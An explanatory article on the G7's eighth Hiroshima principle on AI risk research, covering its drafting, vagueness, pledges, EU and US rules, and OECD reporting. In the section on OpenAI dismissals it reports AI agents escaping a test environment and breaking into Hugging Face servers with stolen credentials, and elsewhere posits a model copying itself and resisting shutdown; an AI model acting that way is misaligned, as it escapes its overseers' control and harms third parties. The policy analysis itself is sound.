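# The Eighth Hiroshima Guiding Principle on Research into AI Risks

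## What does the eighth principle say, and where did it come from?

In the eighth Hiroshima guiding principle, the Group of Seven (G7) asks organizations that develop advanced artificial intelligence to prioritize research that reduces AI's risks to society, safety and security, and to invest in measures against those risks. The G7 published this voluntary principle in October 2023 as one of eleven.

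The G7 is a forum of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. Japan held the presidency in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit that May, the leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. In their communiqué, quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, they saw a need "to immediately take stock of the opportunities and challenges" of the technology. The work that followed is called the Hiroshima AI Process.

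It produced two texts, both dated 30 October 2023. The shorter, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* (Guiding Principles), has eleven headlines with a few lines of explanation under each. The longer, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (Code of Conduct), repeats the headlines almost unchanged as numbered "actions" and adds detail, so action 8 is a longer version of principle eight. Both texts concern "advanced AI systems", meaning the most capable AI, including generative AI and foundation models (large models that serve as the base for many products). The G7's leaders welcomed the two texts in a statement the same day and called on developers to commit to applying the Code of Conduct.

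On 1 December 2023 the G7's digital and technology ministers combined these texts into a Comprehensive Policy Framework. It has four parts: the principles, the Code, a set of joint projects, and a report on generative AI by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. The main addition was the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, which extends the eleven principles to everyone who deploys, provides or uses advanced AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate", and adds a twelfth on digital literacy and responsible use. It repeats the headline of principle eight word for word but omits the explanation. The ministers acknowledged that only developers can apply some elements but did not list which, so it is unclear what a firm that only uses a chatbot should do about prioritizing safety research.

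### The wording, layer by layer

In the headline, the G7 asks organizations to "prioritize research to mitigate societal, safety and security risks" and to "prioritize investment in effective mitigation measures". A mitigation measure is a tool, control or practice that makes an identified risk less likely or less harmful, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from helping to design a weapon.

The G7 does not define the three kinds of risk. The best guide is a list in action 1, the Code's action on testing, of dangers that testers should look for:

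- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy
- disinformation and other threats to democratic values and human rights
- events that set off a chain reaction across a city, a community or a whole field of activity

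Nothing in action 8 refers back to this list, but it is reasonable to suppose that the drafters had the same dangers in mind.

One explanatory sentence follows the headline and is identical in both texts. It covers "conducting, collaborating on and investing in research", so a developer can do the research itself, work with others or fund someone else to do it. The research should advance "AI safety, security and trust" and address "key risks", a term the G7 again leaves undefined. The sentence also covers investment in mitigation tools.

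In Action 8, the G7 goes further than principle eight by adding a list of research themes: upholding democratic values, respecting human rights, protecting children and vulnerable groups, safeguarding intellectual property and privacy, and avoiding harmful bias, disinformation and the manipulation of information. The words "such as" introduce the list, so these themes are only examples. The selection is odd because the principle's headline also covers safety and security, yet every theme concerns social or legal harms. The list omits weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A developer who works on these can still cite the general words "AI safety, security", which easily cover them.

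Organizations should also manage the risks of their systems, "including environmental and climate impacts", and the G7 encourages them to share research and good practice on reducing risk.

The verbs also change between the Guiding Principles and the Code. In the Principles, the G7 writes, "we call on organizations to abide by the following principles". The Code opens with nearly the same words, but action 8 reads "Organizations commit to conducting, collaborating on and investing in research", as if they had already agreed. Only the first and eighth of the eleven actions say that organizations "commit"; the others mostly say that organizations "should" do something or encourage them to do it. The G7 describes the Code in its first paragraph as "voluntary guidance", so the commitment can only be real for an organization that endorses the Code.

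### Research clauses in actions 1 and 7

The G7 asks for research in Action 1 of the Code as well as in Action 8. Under the closing paragraph of Action 1, organizations "should also endeavor to advance research and investment" on technical properties including security, safety, fairness and transparency. The paragraph also lists explainability and interpretability, which concern how a model arrives at its outputs, and robustness against misuse, which is how well a system's safeguards hold when someone tries to abuse it. This passage is more informative than Action 8 for readers interested in technical safety, because it names actual research fields. It is also weaker, because it uses "endeavor" where Action 8 uses "commit".

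The other clause, in Action 7, is narrower. It concerns provenance, or ways to show where content came from and whether AI made it, such as invisible watermarks. The G7 asks organizations to collaborate and invest in research, "as appropriate", to improve the state of the field. Neither clause appears in the shorter Guiding Principles.

### Where the wording came from

Much of this language is older than the G7 texts. On 21 July 2023 the US government announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, which ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight commitments, and the seventh is about research on societal risks. Set beside action 8, it looks like this:

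| White House, commitment 7 | G7, action 8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems" | "Prioritize research to mitigate societal, safety and security risks" | Three kinds of risk instead of one; the aim is now to reduce them |
| No counterpart | "prioritize investment in effective mitigation measures" | New |
| "advancing AI safety research" | "conducting, collaborating on and investing in research" | More specific about the means |
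| "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination" | "avoiding harmful bias, mis- and disinformation, and information manipulation" | Disinformation is new; discrimination is gone |
| "protecting privacy" | "safeguarding intellectual property rights and privacy" | Intellectual property is new |
| "protecting children" | "protecting children and vulnerable groups" | Wider, and now a research theme |
| "empowering trust and safety teams" | No counterpart | Gone |
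| "working to proactively manage the risks of AI" | "work to proactively manage the risks of advanced AI systems" | Nearly the same; climate impacts are new |
| No counterpart | Democratic values, human rights, sharing of research | New |

The G7 names the OECD's AI Principles as the foundation of its texts and does not mention the White House, so any borrowing from the White House is an inference, though a strong one. Both passages end with the hope that the benefits of AI "can be realized". In both documents, the item on research comes directly before one on using AI to address the greatest challenges of society or the world. The White House had also announced in July that it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct".

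The research paragraph in action 1 seems to have the same origin. The seven companies promised, in their first commitment, on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), to advance research on interpretability and on robustness against misuse. The G7 kept both topics and added half a dozen more, but only asked organizations to try to advance the research. Its paragraph begins "Organizations making these commitments", which is close to the White House's stock phrase "Companies making this commitment".

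This may also explain why action 8 uses the verb "commit", which is puzzling in a Code that carries no signatures. In Washington the verb was accurate, because seven named companies had agreed to the text. The drafters most likely kept it when they adapted the passage, although they may have chosen it deliberately to make endorsement mean something. In December the ministers did plan a website listing organizations that commit to the Code.

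Between July and October the principle went through at least two drafts. The G7's digital ministers published a list of ten possible principles on 7 September 2023, and this one was already eighth. Its first half then concerned "societal, environmental and safety risks", and its second half "investment on mitigations". By October "security" had replaced "environmental", and the mitigation measures had to be "effective". Action 8 of the Code still mentions environmental and climate impacts. It looks as if the drafters moved the subject from the headline to the detailed text, perhaps as a compromise, but the published drafts give no reasons.

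The European Commission released the second draft, the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023), with a survey of interested parties that opened on 13 October, only 17 days before the final text. The headline of principle eight already has its final form in that draft. The explanation lacks only the idea of "trust", which the G7 added to "safety" and "security" before publication. Other principles changed more. The G7 dropped the demand for "audits" of training data from the eleventh, and required watermarking only "where technically feasible". Principle eight apparently gave governments and industry little to argue about, since it asks for more research without setting a figure.

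### Support for the process, and later G7 statements

The principles have since gained support well beyond the G7. In May 2024 Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support the spirit of the process. Newsday reported that it started with 49 countries and regions. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 57 countries and one region in October 2025, in its *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025). By August 2026 the group had 69 countries plus the European Union, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). A parallel Partners' Community of companies and international organizations had 52 members by October 2026, twice as many as a year before.

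These numbers measure goodwill towards the process as a whole. Principle eight addresses developers, and a government that joins the Friends Group does not bind the companies on its territory to follow it. The group has not focused on safety research either. In its March 2026 action plan, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) sorted its projects into AI governance and the deployment of AI in society. Most are workshops, training courses and websites. The closest to principle eight are a workshop by the European nonprofit SaferAI on modelling large-scale risks from the most capable AI, and a plan by the Japanese technology company Fujitsu to share research on risk assessment. No project on the list is a fund for safety research.

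The G7 has kept endorsing the process while saying little about research. The ministers' framework of December 2023 repeated the principle in full. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the ministers said they "remain committed to advancing the Hiroshima AI Process outcomes", as Arab News (2024) reported, and agreed to promote the principles and the Code. This was a general endorsement of all eleven principles, including the eighth.

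By 2026 the G7 was putting less emphasis on research into AI risks. In their Paris declaration of 29 May, its digital ministers welcomed the growth of the Friends Group and praised the revised Reporting Framework, the OECD's public questionnaire on how organizations apply the Code, but did not repeat the request that developers prioritize research on risks. The stock phrase of 2023, "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, had become "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI. At the Evian summit in June, the G7's leaders devoted one paragraph of their economic statement to the most capable models. It covers finance, labour markets and cybersecurity, and mentions neither the Hiroshima AI Process nor safety research. According to Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, the leaders did agree at Evian on impartial evaluations and common standards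 for assessing models.

After an online meeting of the digital ministers on 20 October 2026, the French presidency issued a chair's statement on the security of the most capable models that listed loss of control among the risks. In 春夏冬's account, the ministers discussed measures that providers could take at every stage of development, before and during deployment, to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across the lifecycle. This repeats principle one almost word for word, but the account contains no counterpart to principle eight. For further work, the ministers looked to existing bodies, including standards organizations, an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, and the Reporting Framework.

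## How much does the principle ask of a developer?

Principle eight makes it part of a developer's job to do safety research, meaning research to understand or reduce the harm AI systems can do. A company cannot leave it entirely to universities and governments. How much the principle asks of a company depends on what "prioritize" means, which the G7 did not define.

### Prioritize over what?

To prioritize something is to put it ahead of something else, and the G7 did not name the something else. It also set no baseline, no share of the budget, no deadline and no penalty. An invented example shows how much room this leaves. Suppose a developer's total spending on research and development (R&D) triples in two years, while its safety research grows more slowly:

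| Invented company | Before | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All R&D | $5bn | $15bn | +200% |
| Safety research | $250m | $450m | +80% |
| Safety share of R&D | 5% | 3% | −2 percentage points |

This company's managers and a critic could disagree about whether it prioritized safety research, and both answers would fit the principle's text and rest on correct figures. The managers could point out that they raised the safety budget by 80%. The critic could reply that only 2% of the extra $10bn went to safety, and that keeping safety's share at 5% would have required a safety budget of $750m.

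The G7 also used the verb "prioritize" three times in the headlines of principles eight and nine, applying it to research on risks, investment in mitigation measures, and AI that addresses problems such as climate change and disease. It did not rank the three, so a developer that moved money from safety research to medical AI would be moving it from one priority to another.

The introduction to the Code of Conduct comes closest to providing a measure. There, the G7 calls on organizations to follow the actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks". On that reading, spending should be judged against risk, not by the growth rate or the share. A company could fail despite an 80% increase if its models had become far more dangerous, and one with harmless models could pass even after a cut. This standard is sensible, but nobody has a unit of risk to compare with dollars, and each developer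 decides for itself whether it has done enough.

Question 28 of the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, the version of its public questionnaire launched in May 2026, covers the areas in which a company advances "research and investment", and a follow-up covers its main initiatives. Neither has a field for the amount spent. Elsewhere on the form, the OECD invites companies to estimate the staff time and annual expense of their compliance activities, so it evidently does not consider all spending figures too sensitive to request.

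### What counts as safety research?

Even a fixed share would do little to define what the principle asks without a rule on what to include. The hypothetical company's $450m could become $150m or $1bn if its accountants included less or more.

The G7 deals with testing before release in action 1, so a company that runs a standard set of tests on a new model is already doing something the Code asks for under another heading. Designing a better test is closer to research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes audit techniques, benchmarks, risk measurement and the assessment of dangerous capabilities among its research topics. A fair rule would count inventing a test as research and using it routinely as compliance, although the same team may do both.

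Much the same applies to protecting model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Action 6 covers access controls and secure storage, and the OECD puts them in a different part of its questionnaire from research. Installing such controls is ordinary security work, but developing a new way to protect weights from theft would count as research under principle eight, since the principle covers security risks.

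Training a chatbot to be polite is a harder case. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The method owes much to alignment research, and developers also use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. But politeness does little to reduce the dangers listed in action 1, and it helps sell the product. It makes more sense to ask which risk the work is supposed to reduce, and by how much, than to exclude everything a company would do for its customers anyway. That would be too strict, since it would rule out protection against hackers, which customers also pay for.

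The OECD defines safety research broadly. In the section on safety research, question 28 lets a company tick "System performance and outcomes (e.g. accuracy, consistency)" as an area. Accuracy matters for safety in a medical tool, but nearly every developer wants a more accurate model for commercial reasons. A company could therefore tick this box for ordinary product improvement.

The themes in action 8 don't include alignment research or loss of control. Action 1 leads to them indirectly, because self-replication is one of the dangers it lists for testing, and organizations also commit to work with others on measures against those dangers. Suppose a test shows that a model can copy itself to an outside server and resists being shut down. The developer then needs a remedy, and if no reliable one exists, somebody has to do the research.

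This route is weak, however, because the Code gives a developer a reason to study alignment but does not require it. The commitment on testing applies only "as appropriate", and a company that does not look for such behaviour will not find any. A developer could spend its whole research budget on privacy and bias and still satisfy action 8 as written.

### Proposals with a number

OpenAI had already attached a number to safety research when the G7 published its principles. In July 2023 it announced its Superalignment team, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Compute is the processing power used to train and run models. This pledge was far more precise than the principle's word "prioritize" because it specified a resource, a share and a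 period.

OpenAI does not seem to have kept this commitment. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never received the promised allocation. Another Fortune report (2024) described the resignations of the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

The pledge also had a flaw that would have mattered even if OpenAI had honoured it. The 20% applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a developer promises 20 of its 100 units of compute and has 1,000 units four years later, the promise covers only 2% of the new total. The share shrinks as the invented company's did, but here the shrinkage follows from the terms of the promise. Outsiders could not check the allocation either, since OpenAI did not publish the figures. Still, because the pledge gave a specific number,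 journalists could report that OpenAI had broken it. It is hard to imagine a similar report about principle eight.

The other well-known figure dates from October 2023, the month the G7 published its texts. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty co-authors, called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. The invented company would then spend $5bn a year instead of $450m, about eleven times as much.

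The obligation is a share of the current budget, so it grows with the company. But "safety and ethical use" is a broad category, and the larger the required share, the more a company gains by relabelling ordinary product work as safety work. A developer also probably could not find enough good projects and researchers quickly for such a sum. The one-third figure is best read as a judgement that safety should get funding on the same scale as the effort to make AI more capable.

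No 2025 or 2026 pledge or demand for a fixed share of spending seems to have become as prominent. Officials have preferred softer terms, such as "appropriate" resources in the European Union's code for AI developers.

### The case for relying on developers, and the case against

The moral argument for placing the duty on developers is that they create the risk and profit from it, so they should pay to reduce it. In most countries, drug companies likewise pay for trials of their own medicines, but a regulator decides whether the results are good enough. Under principle eight, the developer pays, chooses the research and judges whether it has done enough. One could accept the moral argument and still prefer a levy on developers, with someone else deciding how to spend it.

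There is also a practical reason to expect this research from developers, who have the unreleased models, the compute and many of the specialists. Some research on how a model works inside requires its weights, and in action 6 the G7 asks developers to limit access to those. The Code thus makes some outside research harder, which strengthens the case. Developers can invite outsiders in, but only at their own discretion. OpenAI did so in 2026, when it brought in the nonprofit evaluator METR to investigate an incident involving its own AI agents.

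Critics of this reliance on developers point first to commercial pressure. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter in June 2024 that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, before a planned stock market listing. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told TNW, in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to the head of safety. The two accounts may describe much the same arrangement, since the Financial Times had said that senior staff in existing teams were taking over areas such as biology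 and cybersecurity. The reporting structure alone doesn't show whether the work suffered.

Commercial pressure can also help. A company that sells a dangerous product may lose customers and face lawsuits, and it learns things from the product's use that laboratory tests would have missed. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made a version of this argument about research in general, saying that combining it with deployment speeds up "feedback, learning cycles, and rigor" (Financial Times interview, relayed by TechBriefly, 2026). The argument is convincing for faults that users notice and complain about, but much less so for a rare catastrophe or for harm to people who are not customers.

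A developer also controls what its researchers publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish work on the risks of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks. He also said communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The economist Tom Cunningham, who left the company in September 2025, complained in a farewell message of a "growing tension" between rigorous analysis and informal promotion of OpenAI, according to TechBriefly. The views of two people who chose to leave one company do not show how common the problem is, but the two made similar complaints despite working on different subjects.

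Developers can fairly argue that some results should stay private. A detailed paper on how to remove a model's safeguards, for example, would help attackers. That risk justifies withholding the method, but not the finding that the safeguards are weak. The G7 did not make this distinction. It only encourages organizations to share research, so a developer that publishes nothing can still claim to have followed action 8.

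Finally, research on safety can speed up the development of more capable AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better at following instructions, and therefore far more useful as products. A company that chooses its own projects will tend to favour safety work that also improves its products. Developers are more likely to adopt the methods that come from such work, but research with no commercial benefit may get only the money left over. This is a reason for outside funding and outside scrutiny of the mix of projects, but hardly a reason to release developers from the duty.

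### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 involved several of these concerns. In July the company disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI later fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

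The three researchers published a letter on 8 October. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also focuses on their fear that the dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking up.

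OpenAI gave a different account in a statement the next day, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News reported that it also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not say publicly what information was involved or which policies the researchers had broken, so an outsider cannot tell who is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, but it may also use a confidentiality rule against an inconvenient employee.

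OpenAI could cite action 6 of the Code, under which companies should guard against insider threats. The researchers could cite action 4, on responsibly sharing information about safety risks, and the passage on collaboration in action 8. The G7 did not explain how to weigh these provisions against each other, and it included no protection for employees who do the research.

### What do binding rules require?

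Binding rules on advanced AI now exist in Europe and in some US states, but they mostly concern risk management and disclosure. The European Union's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as chatbots. Providers can meet these obligations by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by showing compliance in another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The obligations took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

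Measure 8.2 of the EU code is the closest counterpart to principle eight. It requires providers to give appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists these resources as staff, money, information and compute, which is more concrete than anything in action 8. But neither "appropriate" nor "prioritize" specifies an amount. The resources are also for those who oversee, own, monitor or check the company's risks, so a provider could comply without funding any projects on new safety methods.

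The EU code may still lead to research in practice. Providers must assess systemic risks, including loss of control, and keep them at an acceptable level, and existing methods may not be good enough for that. The same reasoning applies to self-replication in action 1 of the G7's Code, except that in Europe a regulator can demand information and restrict a model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require safety research either. Large developers of the most capable models must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and respect whistleblower protections. They must also follow their framework, so a promise in it to do research could become enforceable. That may give a cautious company a reason to leave the promise out. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also centres on published frameworks and incident reports.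 A developer could satisfy both laws using existing safety methods, without a research programme.

In a June 2026 study, the French AI safety organization CeSIA compared version 2.0 of the OECD's questionnaire with the AI Act and the EU code to see how far the G7's system overlaps with Europe's. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026) reports that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU regime covers, and that 58% of these, or about 46% of all the questions, show strong or partial alignment.

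These totals do not show whether the research questions are among the 80%. The questionnaire has 31 main questions, so if CeSIA counted those, about six have no European counterpart. Question 28, on safety research, could plausibly be one of them, because the EU code contains no general duty to do such research, though CeSIA may have matched the question to measure 8.2 or to the rules on security. Question 29 covers research on socio-economic and environmental matters. The AI Act partly matches the environmental half, since it requires providers to document how much energy a model uses, but not to research ways of reducing it.

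## What have companies reported about their safety research?

Most of what companies have told the G7 about principle eight is in their answers to the OECD's Reporting Framework. In March 2024 the G7's ministers promised a way to monitor how organizations apply the Code of Conduct. The OECD then designed a questionnaire, tried it out that summer and launched it in February 2025, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), a study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.) Participation is voluntary, and the OECD publishes each report in full under the organization's name without checking its accuracy.

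### Version 1 and its four questions on research

Version 1, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. The sixth section is about research and investment, and the OECD links it to actions 1, 7 and 8, the three actions with research clauses. It has four questions:

- how the organization advances research and investment in security, safety, bias and disinformation, fairness, explainability and interpretability, transparency, robustness and trustworthiness
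- how it collaborates on and invests in research on the provenance of content
- whether it takes part in projects, collaborations and investments that support safety research and tools for evaluating and mitigating risks
- what research or investment it pursues to minimize socio-economic and environmental risks

In a separate section on governance, the OECD asks how each organization shares research and good practice on managing risk. These questions cover most of action 8, but not its call to "prioritize". A company can answer all of them without giving a budget, a number of researchers or an amount of compute, and no question covers how the company weighs safety research against its other work.

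Twenty-five organizations reported in 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, five of the seven companies that had signed the White House commitments of July 2023. The other two, Meta and Inflection, did not report. Nine Japanese companies (including Fujitsu, NEC and NTT), a Korean preparatory school and three firms with fewer than ten employees also reported.

The OECD set no limit on length, and the reports vary widely. In a table of the first 24 reports, Bogen and colleagues list nine pages for the German consultancy Data Privacy and AI, 10 for Anthropic, 28 for Google, 30 for OpenAI and 60 for Microsoft. The Japanese companies' reports have between 10 and 18 pages each.

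### What OpenAI and Anthropic answered

OpenAI and Anthropic both filed on 15 April 2025, and they took opposite approaches to the same questions.

OpenAI wrote actual answers. In OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, which answers the questions of version 1 despite its title, the company describes four kinds of internal research:

- robustness, where dedicated teams look for ways to make models fail
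- interpretability, with links to two studies of what happens inside its language models
- bias and fairness, with a link to a study of fairness in ChatGPT
- misuse, where it refers to its published reports on covert influence operations

OpenAI says it supports outside research through grants and fellowships, partnerships with academic laboratories and nonprofits, and challenge programmes that reward people for finding weaknesses. It names no grant recipients or research partners in this answer. It also says it invests "heavily" in internal research but gives no amount.

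OpenAI's answer on joint safety projects and mitigation tools only refers to its earlier answer on watermarks and other ways to label AI-generated content. That earlier answer mentions a $2 million fund that OpenAI set up with Microsoft, but the fund supports AI education. OpenAI gave the same cross-reference for the question on provenance research, where it makes sense, so this is probably a copying mistake. The OECD checks that organizations have answered every question and that their links work, but neither check catches a reference to the wrong answer.

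OpenAI's answer on sharing research reflects action 8 more clearly than anything else in either report. Its headings include "Protecting Children and Vulnerable Groups", "Upholding Democratic Values and Respecting Human Rights" and "Avoiding Harmful Bias", which repeat the themes of action 8 almost word for word. Under the first heading, the company names partners, including Thorn and the Tech Coalition, with which it works against child sexual abuse material. OpenAI evidently consulted the Code of Conduct when writing this answer, but it could just as well have sorted existing projects under the G7's headings as chosen them because of the Code.

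OpenAI does not mention alignment research by name in its account of its safety research. The company had dissolved its Superalignment team eleven months earlier, and in its answers on research it does not say what happened to that team's work or to the 20% pledge. The OECD did not ask what companies had stopped doing, so OpenAI could leave this out without saying anything false.

In all four answers on research, Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers the reader to named parts of the company's Transparency Hub website, such as "Public Benefit Research and Support" and "Economic Impact Research", and names no team, project, partner or tool. In its answer on governance, Anthropic says it builds its most capable models "in order to conduct empirical safety research" and to deploy useful commercial models, which is a stronger claim about safety research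 than any in OpenAI's report. The OECD does not ask how the company divides its money and compute between those two purposes.

These short answers make the report less useful as a record, though they don't mean that Anthropic does less safety research than OpenAI. They send readers to Anthropic's own web page, which the company can rewrite at any time. Someone who looks there in 2027 may find a description of the research Anthropic does then, with no way to tell what the page said in April 2025.

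### Readings by the OECD and Brookings

In September 2025, the OECD published its own analysis of the first 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, by Perset and Fialho Esposito. According to an OECD summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, investment in AI safety "is growing". Organizations were putting resources into fields including cybersecurity, bias detection and fairness evaluation, through their own research and development, open-source contributions and partnerships with governments, universities and civil society.

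The list of fields and methods is believable, since somebody would notice if a company described a partnership that did not exist. The claim that safety research was "growing" is harder to accept, because this was the first round of reports and the form did not ask about spending in any year. Companies may well have been spending more, given how fast the whole industry was expanding, but the questionnaire could not establish that, or whether safety research was growing faster or slower than everything else.

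Bogen and colleagues reviewed the 24 reports filed by late November 2025 and ran a survey that drew 110 responses. They also interviewed people who had helped design the framework, representatives of civil society, and practitioners at major developers and deployers. They sought out people who had not taken part because earlier studies had relied on organizations that had.

Their main criticism is that most answers, even the relatively detailed ones, "remained high-level and difficult to verify". Most organizations did not separate practices already in use from plans and pilots. They described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results showing whether the programmes worked. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other material, and about a third referred back to their own earlier answers. Some organizations said little about research investments because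 such research fell outside their business.

The survey supports this criticism less than its size suggests. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail, so their responses are better evidence of how little known it is than of the quality of the reports. The judgement of the companies' answers presumably rests mostly on the researchers' own reading. That judgement fits the reports of OpenAI and Anthropic well. Bogen and colleagues describe both approaches without naming the companies. Some developers of large models wrote at length but stayed vague about how their policies work in practice, while others gave short, uniform answers with links. The researchers found it paradoxical that companies with the most public attention and the most capacity to answer in detail may end up giving less detail.

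The questions were partly at fault. When the OECD asked whether an organization does something, the answer tended to confirm it and add little. Bogen and colleagues recommended adding quantitative measures, saying which parts of a report independent auditors had checked, and putting information in the answers themselves, even if companies had to copy it from elsewhere. They also suggested that a good report might discuss how far safety teams are independent of product teams and commercial pressure, which would be one of the most useful things to know for principle eight.

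### Peer learning or ranking?

Participating companies have responded to such criticism by saying that the framework is a way for organizations to learn from each other. The OECD, which has reported their view sympathetically, says participants "strongly object" to any ranking of the reports because it could penalize honesty and discourage others. Researchers at the University of Tokyo heard the same objection when they interviewed 11 participating organizations and proposed a system for scoring reports. Four of those organizations were American, and most of the rest were Japanese.

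There is a serious worry that scoring companies' reports could discourage honesty. Suppose one company reports that its method for detecting deceptive models fails in a third of tests, and another writes that it is committed to world-class research on deception. A careless scorer would give the second company the better mark, and the next year the first company would write the same kind of sentence. Because reporting is voluntary, a company with a poor score could also stop reporting.

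But this argument against scores doesn't justify leaving out the facts. The OECD could publish the number of full-time safety researchers at each company without ranking anyone. Readers would surely rank the companies themselves, and some companies would object to that too, but the framework's stated purpose includes "comparability" as well as transparency.

Companies also need more detail than the reports contain if they are to learn from each other. A developer that wants to set up an interpretability team would want to know how many people OpenAI assigned to the problem, what they tried and what failed. It would learn from OpenAI's report only that such research exists and where to find two publications, which its researchers had probably already read. A general description may be more helpful to a small company with no safety staff, because it shows what kinds of work larger companies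 do.

### What changed in version 2.0?

The OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026, four months after the Brookings study, following a pilot with organizations from seven countries. It wanted a simpler form that would attract smaller companies. Respondents now say whether they develop models, develop applications or deploy AI, and the OECD marks which questions it recommends for each role. Many open questions have become lists of boxes to tick. The questions on research changed as follows:

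| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of research | Open question on how the organization advances research | Question 28: eight boxes plus "Other", then an optional description |
| Bias, fairness and disinformation | Named as research areas | No box under these names |
| Provenance research | Open question | Question 27.C: yes, no or not applicable, for organizations that use labels or watermarks |
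| Joint projects and mitigation tools | A question of their own | Partnerships and open-source safety tools, as examples in the optional description |
| Socio-economic and environmental research | Research to minimize risks | Question 29: research on "considerations", with an optional description |
| Sharing research | Open question on how | Question 24: yes, no or not applicable, then a required description |
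| Spending, staff and compute for research | No question | No question |

With the boxes, the OECD no longer has to interpret pages of prose to count how many organizations report interpretability research. The boxes also leave companies less room for evasion, since a company must tick "Explainability or interpretability" or leave it blank.

In another respect the form has become less demanding. In version 1 the OECD asked how an organization advances research, but in question 28 it now asks whether the organization does so. Bogen and colleagues had blamed this kind of question for thin answers. The follow-up on main initiatives does give good examples: dedicated safety teams, funded research programmes and published research. It also lets companies state which results they share publicly. However, the follow-up is optional, since it lacks the asterisk the OECD uses to mark required answers.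 A company that shares its research must describe how it does so, but it does not have to describe the research.

Neither bias nor disinformation has its own box, which is odd because actions 1 and 8 mention both. "Information integrity" is a fair substitute for disinformation, and the difference may be only one of wording. The nearest box to bias is "Data quality and representativeness", which is narrower. A hiring tool can treat applicants unfairly because its training data left out certain groups, but also because of how the developer tuned the model or how an employer uses it. A company that studies the last two causes would have to tick "Safety" or "Other". The OECD does ask about fairness elsewhere on the form, in a question on how organizations collect and prepare data.

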